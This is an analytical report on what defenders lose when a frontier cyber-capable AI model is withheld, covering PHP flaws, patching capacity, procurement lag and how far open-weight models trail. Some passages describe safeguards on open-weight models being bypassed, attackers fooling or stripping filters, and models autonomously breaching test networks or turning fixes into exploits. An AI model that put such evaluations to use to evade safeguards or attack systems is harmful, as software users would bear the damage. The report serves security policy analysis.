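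EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that Calif, a security firm, used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify one of the flaws. Accounts of the other tools differ. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes audits with OpenAI and Google models, while *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) mentions services from Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same vulnerabilities in their own audits. Because several teams found the flaws, the loss of any one model would probably not have left them hidden for long. GPT-5.6 Sol had also been publicly available since July, so this is an example of defenders succeeding with a model that was not withheld.

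Fixing the problem was slower than finding it. According to Greig, a security audit had turned up signs of one flaw in 2024. The possible fixes risked breaking existing websites, opening new ways to crash a server or forcing changes to many third-party extensions. The security team decides by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix. Nobody knew how to exploit the flaw, so the team kept putting other work first.

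Calif's report of 11 August, together with the other findings, made the full impact clear, and the fix became the top priority for the Foundation's security staff. A convincing demonstration of an attack can therefore help defenders a great deal, even when they already know about the bug. Misuse classifiers tend to block this kind of work. It is unclear how much the model contributed to Calif's demonstration, though, since Calif credited a human researcher with first discovering the vulnerability and developing an exploit.

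The fix took ten weeks, even as the top priority. Secrecy broke down in the last days. EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026) reports that Amazon logged an attempted exploit on 17 October, four days before the release, although Amazon couldn't tell whether it would have worked. Rumours spread on social media, Calif published a revealing video by mistake, and the Foundation brought the release forward by a day. One distributor then published the fix early, so attackers could study it while most users were still waiting for it.

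This problem is likely to get worse for all software. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can turn public hints about a flaw into a working exploit. That makes a slow, careful release more dangerous, because it gives attackers more time to use whatever leaks.

Four weeks after the October patch, the PHP project fixed seven more critical flaws. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one of them came from an incomplete October fix. By then, Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) described the October flaws as "widely exploited".

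The patches also helped only where they were installed. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that the project no longer fixes. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. OpenSSF, a foundation that supports open-source security, makes the general point in *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) that work remains after a release.

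If withholding a model delays a fix, websites that install updates slowly are protected later, but websites that never update lose nothing. Moody's, the credit-rating firm, has found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to an October headline in Infosecurity Magazine. If every website took three months, a fix released two months late would still protect each of them two months late. A website that never updates may even gain a little from the delay, because publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw is. If Cisco's estimate is right, earlier discovery of the PHP flaws could have protected at most about half of the vulnerable systems.

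### How far patching capacity limits the loss

Suppose the maintainers of an image library can fix ten flaws a month. The next-best model finds 30 real flaws a month in their code, and the withheld model would find 50. The maintainers fix ten either way, so on this argument, until somebody pays for more maintainers, they lose nothing by not having the stronger model.

The weekly figures from Project Glasswing fit this picture, but the argument doesn't account for maintainers choosing which flaws to fix. If one flaw in ten is critical, maintainers would get three critical flaws a month from the next-best model and five from the withheld one. By fixing the worst first, they could use the withheld model to remove two more critical flaws a month with the same amount of work. This only helps if they can tell which flaws are critical, and Claude's severity ratings have been a poor guide.

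A stronger model might also raise the limit of ten. Suppose a volunteer has 12 hours a week, each report takes one hour to check, and each repair takes four. If half the reports are false, each fix takes two hours of checking and four of repair, so the volunteer manages two fixes a week. Suppose a better model brings false reports down to one in ten and drafts patches that halve the repair time. Each fix then takes a little over three hours, and the volunteer manages almost four a week. If the model only found more flaws and half its reports were still false, the volunteer would still manage two.

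Which of these cases is closer to reality depends on the project. KIberblick runs its own AI scanning effort, and it checks every finding and attaches reproducible evidence before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them, several times the share for Anthropic's reports. The effort is tiny and the figure is self-reported, but the difference suggests that careful checking leads the same maintainers to fix more flaws. Checking takes staff time as well as a good model, so defenders could improve it without a stronger model.

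Capacity can grow in other ways too. Mozilla raised its monthly output of security fixes more than tenfold by moving people onto the job. The PHP Foundation, facing an influx of AI-assisted reports, used grant money to add an engineer for a short period (Barron, 2026, *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*). *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) describes a larger commercial effort by the IBM subsidiary. In August Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, which can pay for the model's work on patches. But "Credits are not maintainers", as The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) notes, so the fund mostly helps projects that already have people.

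Most of this growth comes too late to matter if the model is withheld for two months. Over a year it could matter a lot, because maintainers would by then be able to use findings that the weaker model didn't produce.

Several Glasswing partners run Mythos Preview on new code before they release it, and Mozilla plans to scan every change as it enters Firefox. A backlog of old flaws doesn't reduce the benefit of these checks much, except where the same few people must both patch old code and check new code.

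These counts are only a rough guide to harm. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited just two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it attributes to Anthropic, and it takes this as a sign that the danger is overstated. The low number could also mean that many of the fixes arrived before attackers could exploit the flaws. But attackers exploit only a small fraction of known vulnerabilities anyway, so many of the missing fixes in the table would never have prevented an attack. The expected harm from a month's delay probably comes from a handful of serious flaws in widely used software, and the PHP flaws illustrate this better than the thousands of open reports.

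### Scans by the developer itself

A developer that withholds a model from every customer can still run it on other people's software. Open-source code is public, so the developer needs nobody's permission to search it. Anthropic made most of its open-source findings this way. In principle, such searches could recover much of what open-source projects lose when a model is withheld.

The developer runs into the same shortage of people. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but had reviewed only about 6,000. Some of the reviewed flaws also remained unreported for lack of capacity. In the November figures, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Some of the remainder, up to about 4,100 findings, were duplicates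 or flaws that others had already reported.

OSS Scanner avoids the delay by leaving the checking to maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, which excludes many of the projects with the longest backlogs.

Waiting also makes the findings less valuable. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In another case, VulnCheck writes, the security company AISLE found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, well before Anthropic's report. The users of that software were no worse off for Anthropic's delay, but if other defenders can find the same flaws, attackers may be able to as well.

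A company's private code is harder to scan because the developer doesn't have access to it. Since August, Anthropic has let business customers submit code to Claude Mythos 5 through Claude Security. They receive findings with suggested patches, but they can't give the model instructions, so they can't ask it for an exploit. This is closer to staged access than to withholding from everyone, and it would end if a developer or government stopped all outside use. It also gives customers less than direct access to the model would. A bank can get its programs scanned, but it can't ask the model to trace an intruder through its network or rewrite an old system in a safer language.

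## How slow procurement changes what defenders lose

Large organisations take a long time to approve new software, which suggests that defenders lose little from a short delay in releasing a model. Suppose a hospital needs a year to approve and install one. If the developer releases the model in January, the hospital's lawyers and security staff spend January and February reading documents, so nobody there uses it in those months, just as nobody would if the developer waited until March. The strongest version of this argument is that most defenders resemble this hospital, so a two-month delay withholds the model when hardly any of them would have been using it.

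The argument is correct about January and February. But the hospital may also finish approving the model two months later than it otherwise would, and the companies that write its operating system and run its cloud services adopt new models much faster than it does.

### What takes the time

*How Long Should an Enterprise Software Purchase Take?* (Rose, 2026) reports on a June 2026 survey of software buyers, most of them at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. The survey found that 72% of their AI purchases over $10,000 took 11 weeks or more, compared with 57% of traditional software purchases. A two-month delay, which is a little under nine weeks, would therefore end before most of these buyers had finished. The figures cover only the time from the first need to the final approval, according to IT Brew's *Why does buying software take so long?*, so installing the software and training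 people take additional time. Levelpath, the company behind the survey, sells software for managing purchases, so it benefits if purchasing looks slow.

Security review was the most common obstacle, with 58% of the buyers saying it had delayed or derailed a purchase in the past year. A coding model has to read a company's source code, and an agent may also run commands on the company's machines, so security staff want to know where the code goes, who can read it there and what the agent could damage. Contract review held up purchases for 54% of buyers. For AI purchases, 58% of buyers involve seven or more people, and 28% involve at least 11.

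Delays continue after the purchase. EMA's *The State of AI Friction* draws on an April 2026 survey of 152 IT and security leaders. Security or compliance reviews had delayed the regular use of AI projects at 82.9% of their organisations, in most cases by a month or longer. Approval doesn't always bring full use either, since more than 80% said they at least occasionally ran AI agents with reduced abilities because of security concerns.

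Data rules can keep a company from using a model even when it has a contract. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days to check them for abuse. Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of this data, and Anthropic told them they could keep using its earlier models. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that companies complained the rule made the strongest models hard to use with sensitive information. In September Anthropic promised a new system that would eventually give these companies the same privacy as before. A bank whose own rules excluded Fable 5 in June would have lost nothing that month if Anthropic had never released it.

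Somebody also has to try the model out. In a survey that Fortune (2026) describes, a third of respondents said their biggest problem was finding time to research and test new tools. One university told EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, that its purchases were waiting for a policy on AI products.

Governments also require formal authorisation. US federal agencies rely on FedRAMP, a programme that checks the security of cloud services. In 2024 an authorisation took over a year on average, but the purchasing agency that runs the programme has announced that it cut the time to about five weeks (GSA, 2025). Five weeks is the typical review time (FedRAMP, 2025) and excludes the months a supplier may spend preparing its evidence.

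OpenAI's case gives a better idea of how long the whole process takes. In August 2025 FedRAMP opened a fast track for AI services that could meet its requirements within two months, and ChatGPT Enterprise was the first on the list (FedRAMP, 2025). OpenAI planned to finish by early November. The FedRAMP marketplace lists the product's certification date as 9 January 2026, almost five months after the fast track opened. On 27 April, more than eight months after the start, OpenAI (2026) announced authorisation at the Moderate level, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. GSA has also issued new terms for buying AI that agencies can put into new contracts at once, ahead of the formal rulemaking, according to Will (2026).

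The tools around a model can arrive later than the model. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, the government version of ChatGPT on the web supports only chat. A government programmer who wants the model to work through a whole codebase has to reach it another way, such as through OpenAI's API, and connect it to the agency's own tools.

Slow approval only postpones use, but a high price can prevent it altogether. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, put the cost of running Mythos at roughly 25 times that of smaller models. A utility that can't afford to scan its code with such a model this year may not be able to afford it next year either, in which case a delay doesn't leave it worse off. Prices do come down, though. GSA has announced a 50% discount on federal agencies' use of ChatGPT for 27 months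 from October 2026.

### New versions under an existing contract

Most of these durations are for a first purchase. A hospital that already has a contract for an older Claude model may only have to change a setting to get the new one.

OpenAI took eight months to get ChatGPT Enterprise authorised at the Moderate level for US government use, but it could then add new models under the existing authorisation. An OpenAI spokesperson said that federal customers got GPT-5.6 one day after its public release on 9 July (Nextgov/FCW, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, 2026). By late July, the Department of Health and Human Services had several of the new models available to all its staff.

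Companies can also get a new model quickly, but an administrator may have to approve it first. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that offers models from several developers, added Fable 5 on 9 June, the day of its release. The model was off by default for business customers, and GitHub (2026) required an administrator to accept 30-day data retention before anyone could use it. In July GitHub decided that new models would be on by default from 26 August unless a company opted out. GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) exempts open-weight models and models outside GitHub's data retention agreement, such as Fable 5. When Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, GitHub (2026) again left it off until an administrator switched it on. The models that developers are most likely to withhold tend to come with such conditions, so companies may adopt them more slowly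 than ordinary upgrades.

Some organisations start using new models within weeks of release. *State of AI Engineering*, by the software-monitoring company Datadog, reports that 17% of the more than a thousand customers in its data were using Claude Sonnet 4.6 within a month of its release. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed executives at 100 large companies. By the end of January, about seven weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.2, 46% of OpenAI's customers in the survey had it in production. PYMNTS's *The AI Model Most Favored by Enterprises Is Not What You Think* covers a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, which wrote that "switching happens in weeks" when new models come out. In that survey, 66% of developers had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier.

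These sources probably all overstate the speed of adoption. Datadog's customers care more about software than most companies do. Wang and colleagues warn that their sample may over-represent organisations that are advanced in AI. They also work for an investor in OpenAI, and Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic. A company also counts as a user even if only one of its teams has switched. In March 2026, 22% of Datadog's organisations still used GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, which suggests many programs keep running on old models long after better ones are available. Adoption probably jumps in the first weeks and then climbs slowly.

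Universities also often adopt new versions without a second review. EDUCAUSE found that only 36% of universities with a purchasing process for AI review a product again when its functions change. Skipping that review may be bad for security, but it shortens the adoption lag.

Some governments are trying to shorten the procurement delay further. In January 2026 the US defence department, now the Department of War (2026), ordered its staff to get the latest models into use within 30 days of public release. The order makes this target "a primary procurement criterion", but it may not be met. In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, Ondrejka (2026) complains that attackers use whatever works while American defenders go through authorisation, procurement, compliance and audit. Ondrejka's company sells software to the military and has a commercial interest in easier access.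 If such efforts succeed, more defenders will use new models in their first two months, and slow procurement will be a weaker reason to think that delaying a release does little harm.

### Which months an organisation loses

Let A(t) be the share of full use that an organisation has reached t months after a model's release. Full use means applying the model everywhere the organisation will eventually want it. Adding up A over time gives a total in months of full use, so two months at half use count as one.

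If the developer releases the model on time, the organisation's total by month T is the area under A from 0 to T. Now let the developer wait d months, and let the organisation start its approval only when the model is out. The whole curve moves d months later. By month T the organisation has had only T − d months with the model, so its total is the area from 0 to T − d. The loss is the difference between the two areas:

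loss = ∫ A(t) dt, from t = T − d to t = T

The formula includes the use an organisation would have made of the model in the last d months before T, when it would have been much further along in adopting it. The argument from slow procurement is based instead on the organisation's first d months, when its use would have been small.

For example, suppose release is delayed by two months, use rises evenly from nothing to full over the 12 months after release, and we count losses up to month six. Without the delay, use would have risen from 4/12 to 6/12 between months four and six, an average of 5/12. Over two months, that average equals 0.83 months of full use, so this is how much defenders lose. An organisation that would have reached full use by month four, whether on release day or later, loses two months.

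Slow adoption postpones the loss but does not remove it. Up to month six, the slow organisation loses less than half as much as the instant adopter. By month 12 it has lost 1.83 months, and from month 14 its loss is two months, the same as the instant adopter's. The hospital with the year-long approval would have started using the model the following January but now starts in March, so it loses January and February, a year later than a faster organisation would have.

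Annual budgets don't change the average time defenders lose when a model is delayed. Suppose 12 hospitals approve software once a year, each in a different month. A two-month delay makes no difference to ten of them, because the model is out before their meeting either way. The other two meet during the delay and have to wait another year. Together the 12 hospitals lose 24 months, an average of two months each. Because most of them lost nothing, someone who surveyed them could easily conclude, wrongly, that the delay was harmless.

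Losses are counted up to month T, when substitutes catch up with the model and its advantage ends. Slow procurement spares defenders much of the loss if that happens within half a year, but almost none of it if the developer's lead lasts longer than a year.

The formula also gives every month of use the same value. In *The Deferral Trap*, Mussington (2026) argues that organisations underestimate the harm of putting off AI adoption, because attackers keep improving and the risk compounds. If that is right, a month of protection next year is worth more than a month now, and a slow organisation could lose more from a delay than a fast one.

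### Approval during the delay

These results assume that an organisation starts its approval process when the model comes out. The argument from slow procurement holds if the organisation can do that work during the delay, because from month two onwards it then uses the model as much as it would have without the delay. It loses only the first two months of use, which would have risen from nothing to 2/12 of full use. That loss equals 0.17 months of full use and doesn't grow afterwards.

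Many organisations will fall in between. The table includes one whose approval process moves at half speed during the delay, so it is one month behind when the model arrives.

| Organisation | Loss by month 6 | Loss with no end date |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts at once | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Takes 12 months, starts approval at release | 0.83 | 2.00 |
| Takes 12 months, half speed during the delay | 0.50 | 1.04 |
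| Takes 12 months, full speed during the delay | 0.17 | 0.17 |

*Months of full use lost through a two-month delay.*

How much procurement work can go ahead while a model is withheld depends on what the organisation has to approve. A contract with Anthropic or a FedRAMP authorisation concerns the supplier and its service, so staff can work on it without the model. They can also install the service and train people with an older model. But they can't test the withheld model on their own code, or find out whether instructions written for the older model work with it.

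Mussington notes that Anthropic published a 244-page description of Mythos Preview when it announced the model, which a company's security staff could have used to begin reviewing it. Staff can't prepare for a model if the developer keeps its existence secret. An open-ended delay, such as Anthropic's pause on general releases, also discourages preparation, because people with other work have little reason to review a model that may arrive in two months or in ten.

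Some preparation is useful whichever model arrives. While waiting for Mythos Preview, several technology chiefs at federal agencies worked with industry to speed up patching, get vulnerability reports as early as possible and automate more of their repairs, according to Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026). Because patching capacity limits what defenders gain from a model that finds more flaws, two months of such work could make the model more valuable when it arrives. But the agencies could have done the same work while using the model, so it is hard to credit the delay with all of this benefit.

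### Models replaced before organisations adopt them

Fable 5.1 appeared 12 weeks after Fable 5. Rose refers to a 16-week cycle for AI purchases, so a company that started buying Fable 5 on the day it came out would have finished about a month after Fable 5.1 arrived. Leaving aside the suspension in June, such a company would never have used Fable 5, so it seems it could not have lost anything from a delay.

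The formula gives a similar answer if T is the month of replacement. With T = 3, an organisation whose use rises evenly over a year loses 0.33 months of full use to a two-month delay, while an instant adopter loses two months. The organisation's loss is this small only if it starts again from nothing with each new model and the replacement arrives on time.

Organisations usually approve a supplier's service, and that approval also covers the next model, as it did with GPT-5.6 for federal agencies. If a company began its approval process because of Fable 5's release, a two-month delay would have left its use at 1/12 instead of 3/12 when Fable 5.1 appeared. The company would also have been two months behind in using Fable 5.1, so its total loss across both models would again have approached two months. A company already buying Anthropic's service for other reasons would have lost much less,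 because its approval process would have continued during the delay.

The replacement may also be late. If a developer holds back one finished model and keeps working on the next, the delay may affect only the first model. But Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining could delay everything it builds on its next model. Counting the loss only up to the replacement's planned date would then leave out most of it.

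In a survey that IT Brew cites, 45% of US software buyers said that their original need had become "irrelevant" before they reached a decision. Those buyers lose nothing from a delayed release, because they would not have used the software anyway.

### The defenders who adopt first

This report has so far treated all organisations alike, from hospitals to makers of operating systems, but *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes how unequal defenders are. Leading-edge organisations, a small percentage of all companies, take the risk of attacks seriously and can change their defences quickly. Trailing-edge organisations have old systems and few security staff, and they are slow to install patches. The paper cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor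 authentication, a basic protection for logins.

Many keystone defenders are leading-edge organisations that adopted new models quickly in 2026. Several of Anthropic's first partners had been using Mythos Preview for weeks before the public heard of it, and Mozilla was shipping the resulting fixes in April. If a model is delayed by two months, organisations this fast lose the full two months.

The hospital shares that loss even if it never buys the model. If the company that makes its operating system finds a flaw two months late, the patch reaches the hospital two months late, and the hospital's procurement department can't change that.

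A simple average over organisations probably understates the loss from a delay. Suppose five keystone defenders adopt a model at once, while use among 95 other organisations rises evenly over a year. By month six, a two-month delay means each keystone defender has lost two months of full use and each of the others has lost 0.83, for an average of 0.89. But if the five provide 60% of the protection that comes from the model, because their fixes reach everyone else, giving them 60% of the weight raises the average loss to 1.53 months. The 60% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real share. Any share above 5%, which is the five's share of the organisations, gives a higher loss than the simple average, and a company whose software runs on a billion devices very likely protects more people than an average firm.

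Two things limit how much trailing-edge organisations gain from other people's fixes. Murphy and Stone note that these organisations often run in-house software that no outside vendor will fix. A hospital that built its own booking system needs someone to scan it, and the hospital's slow adoption delays that work. Hospitals and utilities also have to keep their machines running all day. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt write that installing every patch is disruptive for them and often unnecessary. They add that finding flaws faster helps attackers if the organisations running the software can't keep up with repairs.

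Slow procurement is therefore a better argument for staged access than for withholding a model from everyone. In the example with 100 organisations, if the five keystone defenders get the model on time and the other 95 wait, the weighted loss falls from 1.53 months to 0.33. Most of those 95 would have made little use of the model in that time, and they still receive the fixes.

Staged access works only if the important defenders get access and can use it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect banks, power plants and other essential services in the United States. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April, two weeks after the launch of Project Glasswing, that CISA had no access to Mythos Preview while some other government agencies were already using it. In mid-June, Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reported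 that the agency had received full access about a week earlier, and that the White House had still not set clear rules for how CISA should use the model. For two months, then, CISA was no better off than if Anthropic had withheld the model from everyone, except that it could benefit from what other defenders found.

Officials at other agencies told Washington Technology that the White House's cyber office had largely kept them from making their own decisions about AI models. One cautioned that access was "not some magical silver bullet", because agencies would still have to check each flaw and decide what to do about it. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call access "only the starting point" and write that many critical defenders lack the expertise and money to build a model into their daily work. They want the government to negotiate access for critical infrastructure operators in advance, including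 access to future and cheaper models as well as the strongest. With such agreements, more of the approval work could happen before a model exists.

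## How easily attackers and defenders can use another model instead

Attackers in 2026 could switch models without much trouble. A criminal group doesn't need procurement approval, so if one model became unavailable, its members could try another the same afternoon. How much they lost by switching depended heavily on the kind of attack. Withholding a model made little difference to them only if another model was nearly as good for the attack they were planning.

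### What switching takes

Attackers and defenders go through much the same technical steps when they change models, but defenders also need permission.

| | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Opens a new one after each ban | Needs a contract, often after legal and security review |
| Filters | Has to fool them again, or removes them from an open-weight model | Applies for looser ones, or uses an open-weight model |
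| Computing power | Rents it, or pays a company that hosts the model | Does the same, or uses its own machines |
| Tools | Adapts them to the new model | Adapts them and reconnects them to internal systems |
| Country of origin | Rarely cares | May have to rule out Chinese models |
| Lower success rate | Tries more targets | Leaves flaws for others to find |

Filters make it harder to move between commercial models. When OpenAI tested its models on requests designed to trick them into giving forbidden hacking help, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% and the newer GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. An attacker may therefore get more help from a weaker model that complies.

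Open-weight models have much weaker safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI gave offensive hacking tasks to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and it refused none of them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of the next version, GLM-5.3, in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. None of these techniques worked on Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but SaferAI's result also suggests that the safeguards on Z.ai's models are weak.

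Computing power is less of an obstacle for attackers than GLM-5.3's size suggests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives that size as 753 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, an attacker would need ten AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load the model. But anyone can rent such machines or use the version that Z.ai hosts, which starts at $18 a month. A hosting company may be able to see the requests, so an attacker who wants complete secrecy has to control the machines.

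Running the model is cheap too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July. The paper estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and little more than $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The remaining technical work is adapting the harness. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing a model alone understates the danger, because the danger comes from the whole system of model, harness and tools. If so, an attacker who loses a model keeps most of the system. Mozilla called it trivial to switch models in its bug-finding harness, and an attacker's harness is the same sort of software.

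Someone left with a weaker model can also let it work for longer. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that in tests by Lyptus Research, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks that would take a human expert about 3.1 hours when it could use two million tokens (words or parts of words), and 10.5 hours when it could use ten million. More tokens don't always help, though. In one of AISI's simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of 32 steps and then got stuck.

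A lower success rate matters less to attackers who have many possible targets. A gang that tries the same attack on thousands of companies can tolerate a model that fails nine times in ten, but a spy who wants the files of one particular ministry may not get in at all with that model.

### How far behind the next-best model is

If only one developer withholds its model, the next-best one usually comes from a competitor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on this index and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, about three months ahead. Someone who had to use GPT-5.5 instead was therefore roughly four months of ordinary progress behind, though the margin of error is wide (3 to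 13 months for Mythos Preview's lead alone). By October the two companies were level, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scoring the same on the index (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

If all the leading developers withhold their models, users fall back on open-weight ones. The capability lag is how many months these are behind the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer. AISI measures the lag by finding the closed model that scored about the same as an open-weight model and counting the months between their releases.

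AISI compared models using two kinds of test. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for people with little security knowledge to problems for specialists with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6.

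AISI's longer test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

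Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, used Epoch AI's index, on which GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They appear to have counted back from October, when they published. GLM-5.3 was already in use in August, so AISI's method of counting from release to release would shorten the lag by a month or two and bring the two estimates closer together.

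The lag is shorter for general abilities, which include far more than hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at an average of four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on 3 December.

| Source | What the models did | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber tests | 6–10 |
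| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | 291 cyber tasks | 5.7 |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Index of cyber benchmarks | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General tests | 4 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General tests | 3 |

*The capability lag of the best open-weight models. The AISI rows for July 2026 are for GLM-5.2.*

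It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figures suggest it is, but Epoch AI's estimate for general abilities rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a CAISI analysis in which Chinese models have become much better at hacking since early 2025 but have stayed behind American ones.

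The true lag may also be longer than public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understated the general lag by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. But AISI thinks it slightly underrated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

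A model a few months behind the leading one can be much less capable at cyber tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February estimate that the length of the cyber tasks leading models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, if the leading model can handle tasks that take an expert ten hours, an open-weight model four months behind can handle tasks that take about five and a half hours, and one seven months behind can handle tasks that take about three and a half.

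Averages also hide large gaps in particular skills. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in a browser component into working exploits. In July, CAISI scored the open-weight Kimi K3 at 32%. Goryachev (2026) reports 78.5% for the OpenAI model that came just before GPT-6 Astra. The two tests may have used different settings, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of 46 points.

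If open-weight models are six months behind, attackers who rely on them would have nothing equivalent to a withheld model at any point during a two-month delay. People often argue against withholding models because attackers will soon have something equivalent anyway. This is a much better argument against withholding a model for a year, because these attackers would then have an equivalent for about half of the delay.

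### Why small models could spot Mythos's best-known flaws

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it described several flaws that had survived for years in heavily tested software. The security startup AISLE then reported that even small open-weight models could detect several of these flaws when given the relevant code. If that means small models can do what Mythos Preview does, attackers lost nothing when Anthropic restricted it.

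But AISLE's models had a much easier job. Someone who gives a model the faulty function and asks what is wrong with it has already done most of the search. Suppose the photograph service with the unchecked caption has 20,000 functions, and a small model flags the faulty one nine times in ten but also flags one sound function in 20. The model looks excellent when shown only the faulty function, but running it on the whole program would produce about 1,000 false alarms and at most one real one. It might also miss the flaw altogether if one file reads the caption's length and another copies the text.

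A good way to weed out false alarms is to try to exploit each suspected flaw. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview raised so few partly because it was unusually good at building exploits. Epoch's review of the public evidence found a clear jump in exploit development but no proof of a comparable jump in finding flaws, which earlier models already did well. The large number of flaws found in the spring could also reflect a sudden increase in companies' spending on the search.

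A better harness can partly make up for a weaker model's disadvantage in searching for vulnerabilities. Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology programme, reports that the security engineer Niels Provos reproduced some of Mythos Preview's findings with a harness running two publicly available models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISLE says that its harness, using widely available models, matches or beats Mythos Preview on some open-source code.

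Other models come closest to Mythos Preview at finding flaws, which is also what defenders need most. A maintainer can add the missing caption check without writing an exploit, but an attacker needs one that works. On this evidence, withholding the model probably hurt attackers more than it hurt defenders with good harnesses. The difference isn't clear-cut, though, because defenders also use exploits. The PHP team put off fixing a flaw for two years until researchers demonstrated how bad it was.

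Attackers can also learn from published fixes which code to look at. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's source code but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Attackers can evidently turn published fixes into exploits with an open-weight model, so withholding a stronger model offers little protection against these attacks.

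### A test network that only the newer models could break into

The best evidence that attackers lose something when they have to use another model comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the network.

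AISI spent five months building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In earlier test networks AISI had planted a weak path for the models to find, but here it planted none. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
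|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

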